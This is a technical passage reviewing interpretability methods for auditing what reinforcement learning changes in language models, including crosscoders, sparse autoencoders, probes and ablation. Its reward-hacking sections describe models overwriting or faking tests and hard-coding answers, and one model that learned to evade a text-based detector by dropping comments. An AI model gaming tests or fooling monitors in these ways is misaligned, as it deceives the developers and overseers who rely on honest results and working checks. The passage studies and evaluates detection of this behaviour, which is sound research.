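A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder decides how strongly each feature is active, and its decoder stores the direction that each feature adds. If an auditor trained a separate SAE on each checkpoint, the two dictionaries would number their features differently and might divide up the activations in different ways. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*,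 give its training objective as

L = E[ Σₘ ‖xᵐ − x̂ᵐ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) Σₘ ‖dᵢᵐ‖ ]

The index m denotes the model, xᵐ is that model's activation vector, and x̂ᵐ is its reconstruction from the dictionary. Feature i has one strength, fᵢ(x), but a separate decoder direction, dᵢᵐ, for each of the two models. The first term penalizes poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, penalizes each active feature in proportion to the lengths of its decoder directions, so the crosscoder uses few features at a time.

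The lengths of the two directions indicate which model uses the feature. The relative decoder norm is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ(after)‖ / (‖dᵢ(after)‖ + ‖dᵢ(before)‖)

A value near 0.5 marks a shared feature, a value near 1 marks one found only in the trained model, and a value near 0 marks one found only in the starting model. A shared feature can still have changed, because its direction may differ between the two models.

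### When an old feature looks new

The penalty adds up the lengths for the two models separately. This helps the crosscoder find exclusive features, but it can also make a weak shared feature look exclusive. Suppose a feature is active with strength f, and in the starting model its true direction has length t. If f stays fixed, the crosscoder chooses the length c that minimizes

f²(t − c)² + λfc

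The solution is c = t − λ/(2f), or zero if that is negative. With f = 1 and λ = 0.4, every length shrinks by 0.2, stopping at zero. If training strengthened a feature from 0.15 to 1, the crosscoder records lengths of 0 and 0.8. The relative norm is then 1, which marks the feature as new, although the true lengths would give 0.87. An auditor could therefore conclude that RL created a pathway when it only strengthened a weak one.

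One remedy is to remove the penalty on the length of feature directions. Jiralerspong and Bricken, following earlier work by Minder and colleagues, instead use BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of data. This limits the number of active features without shrinking their directions.

A feature can also look new because training slightly changed when it is active. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consistently found nearly equal numbers of exclusive features in the two models they compared, often active in similar contexts. They suggest that a starting model might have a feature for the assistant refusing a request, and that after fine-tuning a similar feature might also respond to the request itself. In their simulations, features that were rarely active in both models at once appeared as two exclusive features, one per model. In a real audit, the crosscoder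 would then show the change in the refusal feature as one lost feature and one new one.

Many exclusive features are also hard to interpret. In Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' comparisons, they were active about ten times as often as shared ones, frequently in unrelated contexts. The likely cause is competition for space in the dictionary. A shared feature reduces the reconstruction error in two models and an exclusive feature in only one, so an exclusive feature has to be active in more contexts to reduce the total error as much. In simulations, the effect appeared only when space was scarce, which supports this explanation. To reduce the competition, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared use, gave each of these a single direction for both models, and cut their sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual value. Most of the remaining exclusive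 features then had a clear meaning. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

Jiralerspong and Bricken's dedicated-feature crosscoder reserves part of its dictionary for features exclusive to one model. It divides the dictionary into three sets, one for each model and one shared by both, and reconstructs each model using only its own set and the shared one. An exclusive feature therefore has a direction of exactly zero length in the other model. In simulations with known answers, this design found more of the truly exclusive concepts than the standard crosscoder, but it generally produced more false positives, including shared concepts that it labelled as exclusive. Applied to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, it found a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama and several for pro-government narratives about China in Qwen.

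Those two models come from different companies. A model before and after a short RL run may differ in far fewer ways, but the crosscoder reserves the same share of its dictionary for exclusive features however much the models differ. If it reserves 5% for the trained model, the auditor gets thousands of candidate features even if RL created none. These features are labelled exclusive because of how the crosscoder was built, so the auditor still has to check whether each one is actually exclusive to the trained model.

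### A crosscoder that improves the model it describes

Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026), in *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, trained 48 crosscoders (36 with dedicated features and 12 standard) on Qwen2.5-3B and a version of it that RL had taught to call tools. They then passed each model's activations through the crosscoder and let the model continue from the reconstruction. With no other change, the RL model's rate of correct tool choices rose from 19% to 50.1% on average, and the frozen base model's rose from 0% to 6.8%.

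A perfect reconstruction would have left both models unchanged, so the gains must come from reconstruction errors. Shportko and colleagues suggest that the crosscoders discard noise and keep the features that matter for tool calls. Alternatively, the crosscoders may push activations towards the patterns most common in their training data, half of which came from the tool-use data. Either way, the reconstructed model behaves very differently from the one the auditor wants to understand. The auditor could not have predicted this from the size of the reconstruction error, because its correlation with the RL model's gain was only 0.08.

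The researchers call the base model's improvement "capability spillover" and propose that the shared part of the dictionary carries tool-calling ability over from the RL model. One could test this by training a dictionary on the base model alone, with the same texts. If the base model still gained about 7 points, the gain would have nothing to do with RL. The gains also don't show that the dedicated features captured what RL changed, because standard crosscoders, which have no dedicated features, raised the RL model's score by 32.9 points, compared with 30.5 for the crosscoders that have them.

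Steering gives more direct evidence about one feature. When the researchers strengthened a single RL-exclusive feature in the RL model, correct tool choices rose by 65 points on 40 prompts. This was the best result from a search over many settings, and the researchers have not repeated it on new prompts. The score also counts a choice as correct if the name roughly matches any tool listed in the prompt. In the published example, the prompt lists seven functions for lists and strings, and the unsteered model replies that the request is unclear. The steered model makes up a request to split a list into chunks, then calls the right function for it. Strengthening the feature clearly has a strong effect on whether the model produces tool calls, but that doesn't show that the RL model uses the feature to decide when a tool is needed.

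### What RL changes and what imitation changes

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, used crosscoders to compare RL with SFT. They trained RL and SFT models from the same starting checkpoints on the same maths data, first with Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B and later with a Llama model. SFT produced many features with a relative norm above 0.8, while RL produced very few. They found the same pattern when they trained one crosscoder on the starting, SFT and RL models together and measured each model's share of a feature's total decoder length.

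Their objective has the same length penalty that can make weak features look new, so the counts are uncertain. The contrast between the methods is more trustworthy because both went through the same procedure. It also fits Cai and colleagues' finding that SFT changes the weights far more.

Shi and colleagues also compared checkpoints within each run. The 50 most distinctive features stayed largely the same throughout SFT but changed almost completely from one RL checkpoint to the next until late in training. They conclude that RL keeps reorganizing the model's features. However, they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint, and they warn elsewhere that features with the same number in separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. The high overlap under SFT suggests that the numbering carried over to some extent. But there are so few distinctive RL features that small differences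 could decide which ones rank in the top 50, so the list could change between checkpoints even if the model changed little.

To find out why maths training helped on other subjects, the researchers collected questions that the starting model got wrong and the RL model got right. They then looked for features that were more active in the RL model on all five tests of general knowledge, and found 50 in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model. Setting these features to zero in the RL models made the models fail on 14% to 46% of the selected questions. Forcing the features to a high value in the starting models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the starting models' wrong answers on these questions.

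These numbers are less impressive than they look, because the questions were selected so that the RL model got every one right and the starting model got every one wrong. Almost any disturbance would lower the RL model's score and raise the starting model's. A starting model that guessed among four options would get a quarter of the questions right. Some of the effects are well above that, and the same features had effects in the same direction on two further tests, so these features probably do matter. But it isn't clear that they represent a general ability to reason. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, which is about chance for five options, and 50.5% after RL on maths. Part of that improvement could come from handling the question format better.

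### One dictionary for thirteen checkpoints

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, published in September 2026, tracks features through training with a method called Fixed-SAE Track. The researchers saved 13 checkpoints during 600 steps of GRPO on maths problems, counting the starting checkpoint, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. They pooled the activations of all 13 and trained a single SAE on them, with 12,288 features of which 32 can be active at once. Every checkpoint then shares the same feature directions, so the numbering problem disappears. The drift of feature f is

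Δf = āf(T) − āf(0), where āf(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ zᵢ,f(t)

Here zᵢ,f(t) is the feature's strength on prompt i at checkpoint t, and āf(t) is its average over N prompts. Positive drift means the feature was stronger at the final checkpoint, T, than at the start.

Roughly ten features accounted for most of the change near the model's output, at layer 27 of 28. The ones that grew were mainly the formatting and layout features described earlier. About 86% of the total growth happened in the first 50 steps. Which features changed most depended on the algorithm. The most suppressed features overlapped by 61% between GRPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, but the most amplified ones overlapped by only 28%.

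The researchers steered the starting checkpoint by adding the directions of the growing features, multiplied by a strength α. Under strict accuracy, a correct answer counts only if it is inside the wrapper required for the reward, while under lenient accuracy it counts with or without the wrapper.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers with the wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
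| Steered, α = 5 | 0.075 | 0.250 | 0.317 |
| Steered, α = 10 | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Steered, α = 15 | 0.117 | 0.200 | 0.467 |
| Steered, α = 20 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 0.033 |
| After RL | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The published error margins are consistent with a test of 120 problems. If so, steering at the best strength raised the number of strictly correct answers from 6 to 23, compared with 21 after RL. The number of leniently correct answers rose from 33 to 40, which is within the margin of error. So both RL and steering mostly got the model to put its answers in the wrapper that the grader checks. This is unsurprising, because the reward required the wrapper and the starting checkpoint used it only 9% of the time.

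The researchers report in the abstract that steering recovers "around 80%" of RL's performance gain. This figure is best left aside because they never define it, and the shares calculated from their table are higher. Steering raised strict accuracy by 0.142, compared with 0.125 for RL, so it recovered 114% of the gain. It also recovered 115% of the gain in wrapper use. For lenient accuracy the share is 176%, but RL's gain of 4 problems is too small to make this percentage meaningful.

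RL could teach the model more than formatting. The first run had levelled off because its learning rate decayed, so the researchers restarted it with a constant rate for another 2,000 steps. Wrapper use reached 98.3%, and lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% for the starting checkpoint to 40.8% in the same evaluation. This gain can't come from the wrapper, so the model was solving more problems.

A related experiment suggests that new successes may still draw on old abilities. After RL, a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, solved 29 school-level problems that its starting checkpoint had got wrong when it always chose the most probable next token. But the starting checkpoint solved all 29 at least once when the researchers drew 64 random answers per problem, so RL had raised the probability of correct solutions that the model could already produce. The researchers did not repeat this test for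 the longer run, so they can't say whether the same holds there.

The researchers also searched for features the model needs for arithmetic, selecting those that met four conditions, including being active in the starting checkpoint's rare correct answers and growing during RL. When they removed these features from the RL model, its lenient accuracy fell from 35.8% to 24.2% on GSM8K and from 20.8% to 11.7% on MATH-500. Removing a separate set of formatting features changed lenient accuracy by less than a point. Removing the arithmetic features also had little effect on logic puzzles or general knowledge, which suggests that it didn't simply damage the model. The size of the effect is less certain, because the loss on GSM8K was 34 to 37 points in another of the study's evaluations.

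Forcing the same features on in the starting checkpoint raised accuracy by only about 6 points, compared with 34 from RL. The features stay active throughout a solution in the RL model but fade as the solution goes on in the starting checkpoint. So the RL model needs these features for arithmetic, but whatever keeps them active also matters, and the dictionary doesn't identify it.

The dictionary also leaves about half of the variance in the activations unexplained, so it could miss important changes. The researchers measured drift at the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write, so changes that arise only midway through a solution might not appear. They found similar formatting features in 3B and 7B models, but their removal experiments on those models were inconclusive.

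### Changes in computation

Crosscoders and Fixed-SAE Track describe activations, which reflect everything that happened in earlier layers. Transcoder adapters describe what training changed within a layer. Besides its attention heads, each layer of a transformer has an MLP, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, keep the starting model's MLP and train a sparse network T beside it, so that

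MLP_before(x) + T(x) ≈ MLP_after(x)

Every feature in T then represents a change in computation, because the old MLP already supplies everything that stayed the same.

Hu and colleagues applied this to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a version of it distilled by training it to imitate a larger reasoning model. The results therefore concern imitation, not RL. With the adapters in place, the rebuilt model wrote answers as long as the distilled model's and typically recovered 50% to 90% of its accuracy gain over the original model. The rebuilt model also uses the distilled model's attention heads, so they tested those heads with the original model's MLPs. That version showed little sign of the new reasoning behaviour, so the MLP changes were necessary for it.

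A language model sorted a sample of the adapter features by the text that activates them. Only about 8% related directly to reasoning, while about 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science and code, and about half looked like ordinary language features. A group making up 2.4% of all features produced hesitation words such as "wait". When Hu and colleagues removed this group, the answers became less than half as long, but accuracy did not fall on three of the four tests. Most of the improvement did not depend on the hesitation, although an auditor reading the outputs would probably have picked it out as the most striking result of the training.

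The adapters copy the trained model's attention heads without analysing them, so they would miss a pathway that runs through those heads, such as the one behind the hint-following behaviour in *Many Biases, One Circuit*.

### Old mechanisms, new occasions

RL may largely preserve a model's abilities but change when the model uses them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tested this on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a "thinking" model that reasons at length before answering. They first trained a very small SAE on the thinking model's written reasoning to sort its sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal. For each kind, they then found a direction that makes the base model take such a step.

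The base model next solves problems with the thinking model running alongside it. When the two would write different next tokens, the researchers use the SAE to identify which kind of step the thinking model is about to take, and steer the base model towards it. For the four RL-trained models, this recovered an average of 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and thinking models, while steering only 5% to 12% of the tokens. The reported average recovery for distilled models is 11%, but this seems to include a ninth model trained with both methods, since the four purely distilled models average about 8%.

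Control experiments on two of the RL pairs suggest that the choice of step matters. With the right directions but a random kind of step, recovery fell from about 77% to 20–28%. With random directions, the base model did worse than with no steering.

Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mainly teaches a model when to use mechanisms it already has, while distillation installs new ones. The claim about RL has better support than the claim about distillation, because low recovery for distilled models could also mean that the method failed to find the right directions, as the researchers acknowledge. But the evidence about RL is weaker for larger models. On the two harder sets of maths problems, recovery was between 83% and 107% for the two smallest RL models but only 49% to 60% for the 7B and 32B ones, so RL may have taught the larger models something else.

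The more serious limitation for an audit is that the thinking model always determines when to steer. The experiment shows that the base model can carry out the steps when steered, but not how the thinking model determines when they are needed. An auditor who wants to know why a model refuses has the same problem, because nearly any instruction-tuned model can already refuse, and the auditor needs to find what triggers the refusal. If RL mostly changes when a behaviour occurs, the auditor has to explain that timing, which this method takes from the trained model without explaining it.

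### From a change to a reason

Even a perfect list of changed features might not include the one that triggers the behaviour. Suppose a model has a feature for the word "burglary" that is equally active before and after training, and RL strengthened only the connection from that feature to refusal. The feature would have a drift of zero and a relative norm of 0.5, so both Fixed-SAE Track and a crosscoder would mark it as unchanged. The refusal feature would show a large change, but from that the auditor would learn only that the model refuses more often, which they already knew.

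The features that changed may be consequences of the behaviour rather than causes. In a model that has started to refuse, features for apologising and suggesting alternatives will probably be more active. These could rank high on the list, although removing them might change only the wording of the refusal.

In the two-pathway example, a complete list would contain both pathways, each five times as strong as before. To find out which one the refusals depend on, the auditor has to weaken one pathway in the trained model and see whether the refusals stop.

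## Reading a reason from activations with probes

Before auditors can weaken a pathway, they have to find where the model represents the cue that triggers it. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property, such as whether a request is harmful, from the model's activations. If it succeeds, the information is available to later layers, but the probe can't show whether they use it.

### How a probe is trained and scored

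The auditor collects prompts with known labels (y = 1 for harmful, y = 0 for harmless), runs the model on them and records the activation vector h at one layer and one token. A linear probe then computes

P(y = 1 | h) = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Training the probe fits the direction w and the number b to the labels, while the model's weights stay fixed. A simpler method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation of the positive examples minus the average of the negative ones.

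Probes are usually evaluated by their AUC (area under the curve) on held-out examples. The AUC is the probability that the probe scores a random positive example higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank negative examples above positive ones.

A probe can have a perfect AUC without isolating the property it was meant to detect. Suppose harm adds a vector u to the activations and the word "burglary" adds a vector v of the same length, at right angles to u. An auditor who contrasts harmful requests containing the word with harmless requests lacking it gets the probe direction w = u + v. This probe separates new prompts of those two kinds perfectly, but it gives harmful requests without the word the same score as harmless requests with it. If the auditor instead contrasts harmful with harmless requests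 using equal numbers of all four combinations of harm and the word, the word's contribution cancels and w = u.

Even this better probe doesn't show what the refusals depend on. In the two-pathway example, harm contributes 1 to the decision in one trained model and 4 in the other. A probe can rescale whatever it reads, so it detects harm in both models, including the one that refuses mostly because of the word, as long as the signal is large enough relative to the noise.

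A probe may also learn to compute a property from simpler information in the activations. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word keeps wherever it appears. The model's training didn't involve these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word goes with which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe has high accuracy but low selectivity, its accuracy may come more from what the probe learned than from what the model represents.

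### Which features did Tic-Tac-Toe training strengthen?

Tic-Tac-Toe has only 5,478 reachable positions, so a program can find the best move in each and label every position exactly. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) used GRPO to train three instruction-tuned models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters to choose moves. The reward gave equal weight to legality, format and correctness. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct chose the best move in 8% of positions before training and 72% afterwards. Better formatting can't explain the gain, because the researchers had forced the untrained model to use the required template.

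They tested whether the model represents specific properties of the game. Some are easy to read from the prompt, such as whose turn it is and how far the game has progressed (up to three moves, four to six, or more). Others are more abstract, such as the strategic situation (a guaranteed win, or a threat that the player must block) and the symmetry class, which groups boards that are rotations or reflections of each other.

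For each layer they examined, the researchers trained an SAE on ordinary text, so that the game itself would not shape the dictionary. They passed the board activations through it and laid out the results on a plane with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points close together. They then measured how well each property separated the boards along the first axis of the plane, using the statistic

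F = [variation between groups / (k − 1)] / [variation within groups / (n − k)]

for n boards in k groups. As a separate test, they trained probes on the raw activations, without the SAE or t-SNE. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B, with F at layer 12 and the probes at the middle layer. The share of the axis's variation that a property explains follows from F, n and k.

| Property | F, before / after RL | Share of the axis explained | Raw-activation AUC, before / after RL |
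|---|---|---|---|
| Turn | 5,285 / 316 | 49% / 5% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Game progression | 274 / 2,330 | 9% / 46% | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| Strategic situation | 82 / 194 | 6% / 12% | 0.69 / 0.68 |
| Symmetry class | 26 / 12 | 81% / 66% | 0.70 / 0.70 |

The shares for strategic situation assume the five categories in the published algorithm. The AUC for symmetry comes from a test on pairs of boards.

Nagar and Tan conclude that RL neither adds nor removes information about these concepts but changes which of them dominate the middle layers. They think the model improved by relying more on cues in the prompt and did not develop strategic abstractions.

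### How much a t-SNE axis can show

t-SNE mainly preserves neighbourhoods, so the orientation of its map carries little meaning, and its axes are not directions in the model. If two groups lie side by side, F is large on the horizontal axis, but rotating the map by 90 degrees makes it almost zero. Rotation alone can't explain the change here, because Nagar and Tan also found it when they looked for clusters anywhere on the plane. On a scale from 0 to 1, the clusters' association with turn fell from 0.70 to 0.36, while their association with progression rose from 0.48 to 0.62. But these figures come from the same maps, so any other distortion in the maps would affect them too.

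The values also jump between neighbouring layers. After training, F for progression is 2,330 at layer 12, 412 at layer 13, 1,278 at layer 14 and 287 at layer 15. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the model's representation is unlikely to reorganize and revert so quickly. Differences between the separately fitted SAEs and maps are a more likely cause.

One also can't compare F across properties with very different numbers of groups. The researchers describe symmetry, with an F of 12, as staying at noise level, yet its 765 classes explain 66% of the variation along the axis, compared with about 14% for random classes. Boards in one class have the same number of pieces, and therefore the same turn and stage, so the 66% isn't evidence that the model understands symmetry. The pair test avoids this problem by comparing symmetrical boards with unrelated boards from the same stage of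 the game.

The evidence that turn became less prominent in the middle of the network is reasonably good, but the evidence that progression became more prominent is weak. The researchers checked both changes without t-SNE by measuring how much of the largest direction of variation in the raw activations each property explains. Turn's share fell from 15% to 6%, but progression's stayed near 20%. Progression was already ahead of turn before training, and its rise appears only in the processed maps.

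### What the model knows and what it uses

Turn and progression can't account for the model's skill. The researchers built 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one of the opponent's pieces. Turn and progression are the same within each pair, but the best move is different. The trained model found the right move on 72 of the boards it was given and played the partner board's best move on 10, so it must respond to the arrangement of the pieces. Relying on the arrangement doesn't rule out reasoning, even if the arrangement counts as a prompt cue, because the prompt contains everything needed to find the best move.

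Other behavioural results suggest that the model learned something narrow. When two symmetrical boards each had a single best move, the model chose corresponding moves only about 60% of the time, whereas a player that used the symmetry would always do so. The best model's accuracy also fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a grid of characters instead of describing it in words.

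To find out where the model settles on a move, the researchers used activation patching, copying the activations at the answer position from one board in a pair to the other. At layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, while patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. The choice is therefore present at the answer position near the output. The experiment doesn't show how the model arrived at that choice, because the earlier computation could take place at the tokens that describe the board.

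Whose turn it is can be read easily from the model's activations, but is hard to control by changing them. Moves for X are numbered 1 to 9 and moves for O 10 to 18, so switching the turn inside the model should move its answer to the other range. Nagar and Tan tried this by adding the difference between the average activations for the two players, at six layers and many strengths, but the answers never switched range. The trained model must still use the turn somehow, because it made no illegal or unreadable move in 154 full games. It may read the turn from several places, or from a direction other than the one they added.

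The researchers also tested positions that can't occur in a real game. Probes separated these from possible positions with an AUC of 1.00 at every layer, but the model went on proposing moves as usual. This shows that information can be present in the activations without affecting the behaviour. As Nagar and Tan point out, the probe can partly rely on unusual numbers of pieces, so the result doesn't show that the model recognises the boards as impossible. They add that training never rewarded the model for objecting.

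They also repeated the probe training with shuffled labels and never got an AUC above 0.61, which they take as evidence that the probes could not fit just any labels. But they shuffled the labels board by board and scored the probes on new boards, so even a probe that could fit any labels should do no better than chance. A control task in Hewitt and Liang's sense would need random labels that recur across boards, such as one label for each of the 27 possible top rows. A high score on that task would mean the probe can learn new rules from the piece positions.

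A probe with a hidden layer raised the AUC for strategy only to about 0.75, and training the model didn't improve that score either. These weak results don't prove that the model lacks strategic concepts, because all the probes read the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to reason in writing. In one published example, the trained model works out during that reasoning that a move will force its opponent to block. Nagar and Tan acknowledge that their measurements would miss anything computed only at that stage. The model might also represent individual threats without having a general feature for "must block".

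### Probes for reward hacking

Many auditors want to know whether a model is reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a monitor for this from SAE features. They trained two versions each of a Qwen, a Llama and a Falcon model, one on ordinary instructions and one on examples of reward hacking. They then trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. The monitor averages the classifier's scores over the generated text and the last four layers.

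The monitor gave higher scores to new versions trained on mixtures with more hacking examples. The researchers also compared its verdicts with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers. They report F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines the share of flagged answers that are hacks with the share of hacks that the monitor flags. For versions trained on some hacking data, F1 ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. These values are hard to interpret without the hacking rates, because flagging every answer would give an F1 of 0.95 if 90% of the answers were hacks.

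The labels are a bigger problem, because they record which version wrote an answer, not whether that answer was a hack. The two training sets may differ in style and subject as well as honesty, and the classifier could use any of these differences. This would explain why Wilhelm and colleagues often found a signal early in the reasoning, since a version's style can show before it starts to hack. It is also unclear how far the results concern RL, because the main text describes training on example data while the appendix names GRPO, an RL algorithm.

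In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied attempts at programming problems by a single model, Qwen3-8B, which they prompted to pass the tests by any means necessary. A second model labelled each attempt by checking the final files for shortcuts, such as altered tests or hard-coded answers. The researchers compared honest and cheating attempts at the same problem, so a probe could not score well just by detecting problems that tend to elicit cheating.

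The probes' accuracy depended on whether the training labels marked attempts to cheat or successful cheating. On test problems where the model could edit the tests, 2,478 attempts contained a shortcut, but only 333 passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. Two designs of activation probe trained to detect these successes ranked shortcut attempts with AUCs of only 0.30 and 0.65. The same designs reached 0.96 and 0.98 when trained to detect attempts. The choice of label mattered less on problems with read-only tests, where about four in five shortcuts succeeded.

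In *When Reward Hacking Rebounds*, Wu and Tang (2026) wrote 80 pairs of sentences about everyday situations, such as closing a support ticket without fixing the problem versus fixing it properly. None of the pairs were examples of hacking. The difference in mean activations over 60 of the pairs gave a "shortcut direction", which ranked all 20 remaining pairs correctly. They then measured activations along this direction while GRPO trained Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B on coding problems where the models could overwrite the test function.

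Both models first wrote replacement tests that their own code failed, then tried honest solutions. After about 25 steps, they began to replace the tests with statements that print success. The shortcut score rose with the hacking rate, but stayed stable in runs where the models couldn't overwrite the tests. Similar directions for deception and evaluation awareness followed the hacking less closely.

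Wu and Tang infer that these models represent hacking mainly as opportunistic shortcut-taking, not as deception. Their evidence is only correlational. The hacking answers also contain different code from the honest ones, which may affect the score. One test would be to compare the scores of the failed attempts in the first ten steps with those of the later successes. Both should be high if the direction represents shortcut-taking.

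### What a probe adds to reading the output

In Wu and Tang's setting, a simple text search for a rewritten test function would find the attempts. They compare their three directions with each other but not with a detector that reads the output, so their results don't show that the activations contain any information that isn't in the code.

Often the output is enough to tell which pathway RL strengthened. Suppose an arithmetic checker mistakenly accepts a wrong number that appears in the prompt as a hint, and RL teaches the model to copy it. A probe might detect the copying almost perfectly, but so would a line of code that compares the answer with the hint. A probe would be more useful if the model wrote a plausible calculation that ended in the wrong number. RL can reinforce such calculations only if the model sometimes writes them, and copying the hint directly is easier.

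Jiang and colleagues made the comparison on real code. A classifier using 22 features of the final files had an average AUC of 0.985, while their best activation probe had 0.987. Combining activations and file features raised the AUC to 0.997 and caught 99% of shortcuts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The activations helped mostly where the tests were read-only. Where the model could edit the tests, the file features did slightly better on their own.

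The labels also came from a judge that had read the files. A probe trained on them predicts what a reader would say about the output, which is useful for monitoring but gives little evidence of why the model produced it. To find a reason that the output doesn't show, an auditor needs labels from another source, such as the cue effects measured with paired inputs.

One advantage of activations is that a monitor can read them before the model finishes. Three quarters of the way through the final turn, the best activation probe had an AUC of 0.949, compared with 0.902 for a probe that asks the model whether it responded truthfully. Jiang and colleagues did not compare the best probe with a classifier reading the unfinished code at that point.

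### Choosing the layer and token, and reusing a probe

All answers that a model samples for one prompt start from the same activations at the prompt's last token. A probe there can estimate how likely the model is to hack on that prompt, but it can't distinguish a hacking answer from an honest one. Wu and Tang also use the shortcut score to reduce the reward of answers that score above average for their prompt. They describe the score as coming from the prompt's last token, but then every answer to a prompt would get the same score and no penalty. Since the penalty cut Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 99.9% to 24.9%, the scores presumably came from the answers.

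The evidence may be in only a few tokens of an answer. Averaging over the whole text dilutes it, while using only the last token may miss it. Jiang and colleagues' best probe scores every token, using layers 18 and 24, and averages the eight highest scores. It achieved 0.987, compared with 0.974 for an ensemble of 88 simpler probes that used averages and last tokens from 22 layers. An auditor who tries many layers and token choices should choose between them before looking at the test data, because the best of 88 noisy scores will look better than it is. The researchers made this choice by cross-validation on the training problems.

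The contrast used to build a probe also determines how far the probe may carry over to other kinds of text. Wu and Tang built probes from general sentences and applied them to code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) instead uses difference-in-means probes built from coding tasks. Steering the model whenever its activations passed a threshold along the probe's direction also reduced reward hacking in natural-language tasks.

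A probe that works at one checkpoint may fail at the next, because training can change both the activations and the behaviour. Wu and Tang derived the shortcut direction again after RL, and its cosine similarity with the original was at least 0.99, where 1 means an identical direction. This shows that the models still separated the contrast sentences in the same way, but the direction's relationship to hacking could still have changed.

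Their training curves also mix changes in the model with changes in its answers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) avoids this by fixing the directions at one checkpoint and scoring the same inputs at every other checkpoint. An auditor needs this kind of test to follow a representation through training, but needs fresh answers from each checkpoint to find out whether a detector still works.

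Training against a detector can make it fail. When Jiang and colleagues used a detector based on word frequencies as a penalty in GRPO, its AUC on the model's own passing answers fell from 0.96 to 0.14 by step 240. The model had learned to write shortcuts with almost no comments, and the detector missed 339 of 344. An activation probe that was not used in this training still caught 96% of them.

Activation probes also worked as penalties if the penalty was large enough. In training runs without a penalty, 85% of passing answers relied on cheating and 8% of attempts were honest passes. In runs that used the best probe as a penalty, those figures were 1.5% and 31%. A probe that still worked after being used this way would need testing at later checkpoints, because the longest runs lasted only 360 steps and the researchers did not try attacks designed to fool it. Each test requires newly labelling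 a sample of the checkpoint's answers, since the hacks a probe misses can't be found from its scores.

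## Attribution and ablation within one model

An auditor can test whether a behaviour depends on a component by changing the component and running the model again. In the two-pathway example, the model whose word pathway has a strength of 4 refuses 92% of the harmful requests that contain "burglary". Switching off the word pathway lowers the rate to 18%, while switching off the harm pathway lowers it only to 82%. Removing each cue from the prompt would give the same figures, but intervening inside the model also works for cues that no edit to the prompt can remove, such as a belief about the grader.

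Because the pathways in a real model aren't labelled, the auditor has to search through whole layers, attention heads or single neurons, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) lists as the usual scales for causal interventions. At each scale, the result depends on what replaces the original activation.

### Replacing an activation

The basic technique is activation patching, which Nagar and Tan used to copy activations between Tic-Tac-Toe boards. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The auditor saves one component's activation on that prompt, then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing the component's activation with the saved one. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component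 probably helps recall where a landmark is.

Copying a component's activation from one prompt into a run on a different prompt tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the original answer. To test whether the component is necessary, researchers run the original prompt without the component's contribution and check whether the model still gives that answer. A component can pass one test and fail the other. For instance, steering with a feature can show that the feature is sufficient at some strength, but not that the model normally depends on it.

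Removing a contribution is called ablation, and there are three common ways to do it. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its value on another prompt, usually chosen at random. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three on one scale. Take two prompts that differ only in the cue, and let the component's activation be a on the prompt under test and a′ on its partner. Replacing a with the value v gives a dose of

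λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a), where m = (a + a′) / 2

A dose of 1 leaves the activation unchanged, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's value. At a dose of 0, the activation is halfway between the two and no longer shows which prompt the model received.

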